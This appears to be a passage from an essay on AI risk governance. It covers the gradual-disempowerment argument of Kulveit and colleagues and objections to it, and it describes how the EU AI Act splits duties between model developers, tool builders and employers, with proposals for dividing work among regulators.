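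If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would, like some oil states now, have less reason to listen to its citizens. Governments could share out the profits, but people would then depend for their income on a state they had less power over. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich for a time while losing influence, and might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food. They call the alignment of individual systems insufficient because all of this could happen while each AI system followed its instructions.

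This challenges the idea that the weights carry catastrophic risk. The same weights might do no such harm in a society that still depended on human work, and guarding or aligning them would not change the incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the work in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and taxing the revenue they generate. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

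The argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every role, and on voters failing to respond while they still have power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Alignment might also help more than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Carlsmith hopes that people could use safe superintelligent systems to improve governance and decide what to do next, though he agrees that solving alignment may not be enough if competition is strong. Much would depend on whether the models served the public's long-term interests or the immediate aims of whoever paid for them.

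### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems people build with them, a division of responsibility that both sides of the dispute could partly accept. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and similar threats. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from these duties.

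Suppose a software company uses such a model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The software company must manage the tool's risks, keep records and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. An employer that uses the tool must assign that oversight to somebody competent and monitor the tool in use. The model's developer must give the software company the information about the model that it needs to meet these obligations, but cannot know how every employer will use the tool. The employer can notice that the tool rejects good candidates, but cannot find out whether the model would help somebody make a weapon.

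McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division among regulators. A maritime agency would judge AI that plans a ship's voyage, while a national AI regulator would handle dangers that affect several industries, such as booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. The maritime agency would report wider problems to the national regulator and rely on that regulator's knowledge of the underlying models.

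These duties leave some of the dangers unaddressed. A thief who retrains a stolen model will ignore them all. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not have covered the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. And human work as a whole could lose its value even if every employer complied with the rules for its own software, and no developer or employer would be responsible for the overall loss.
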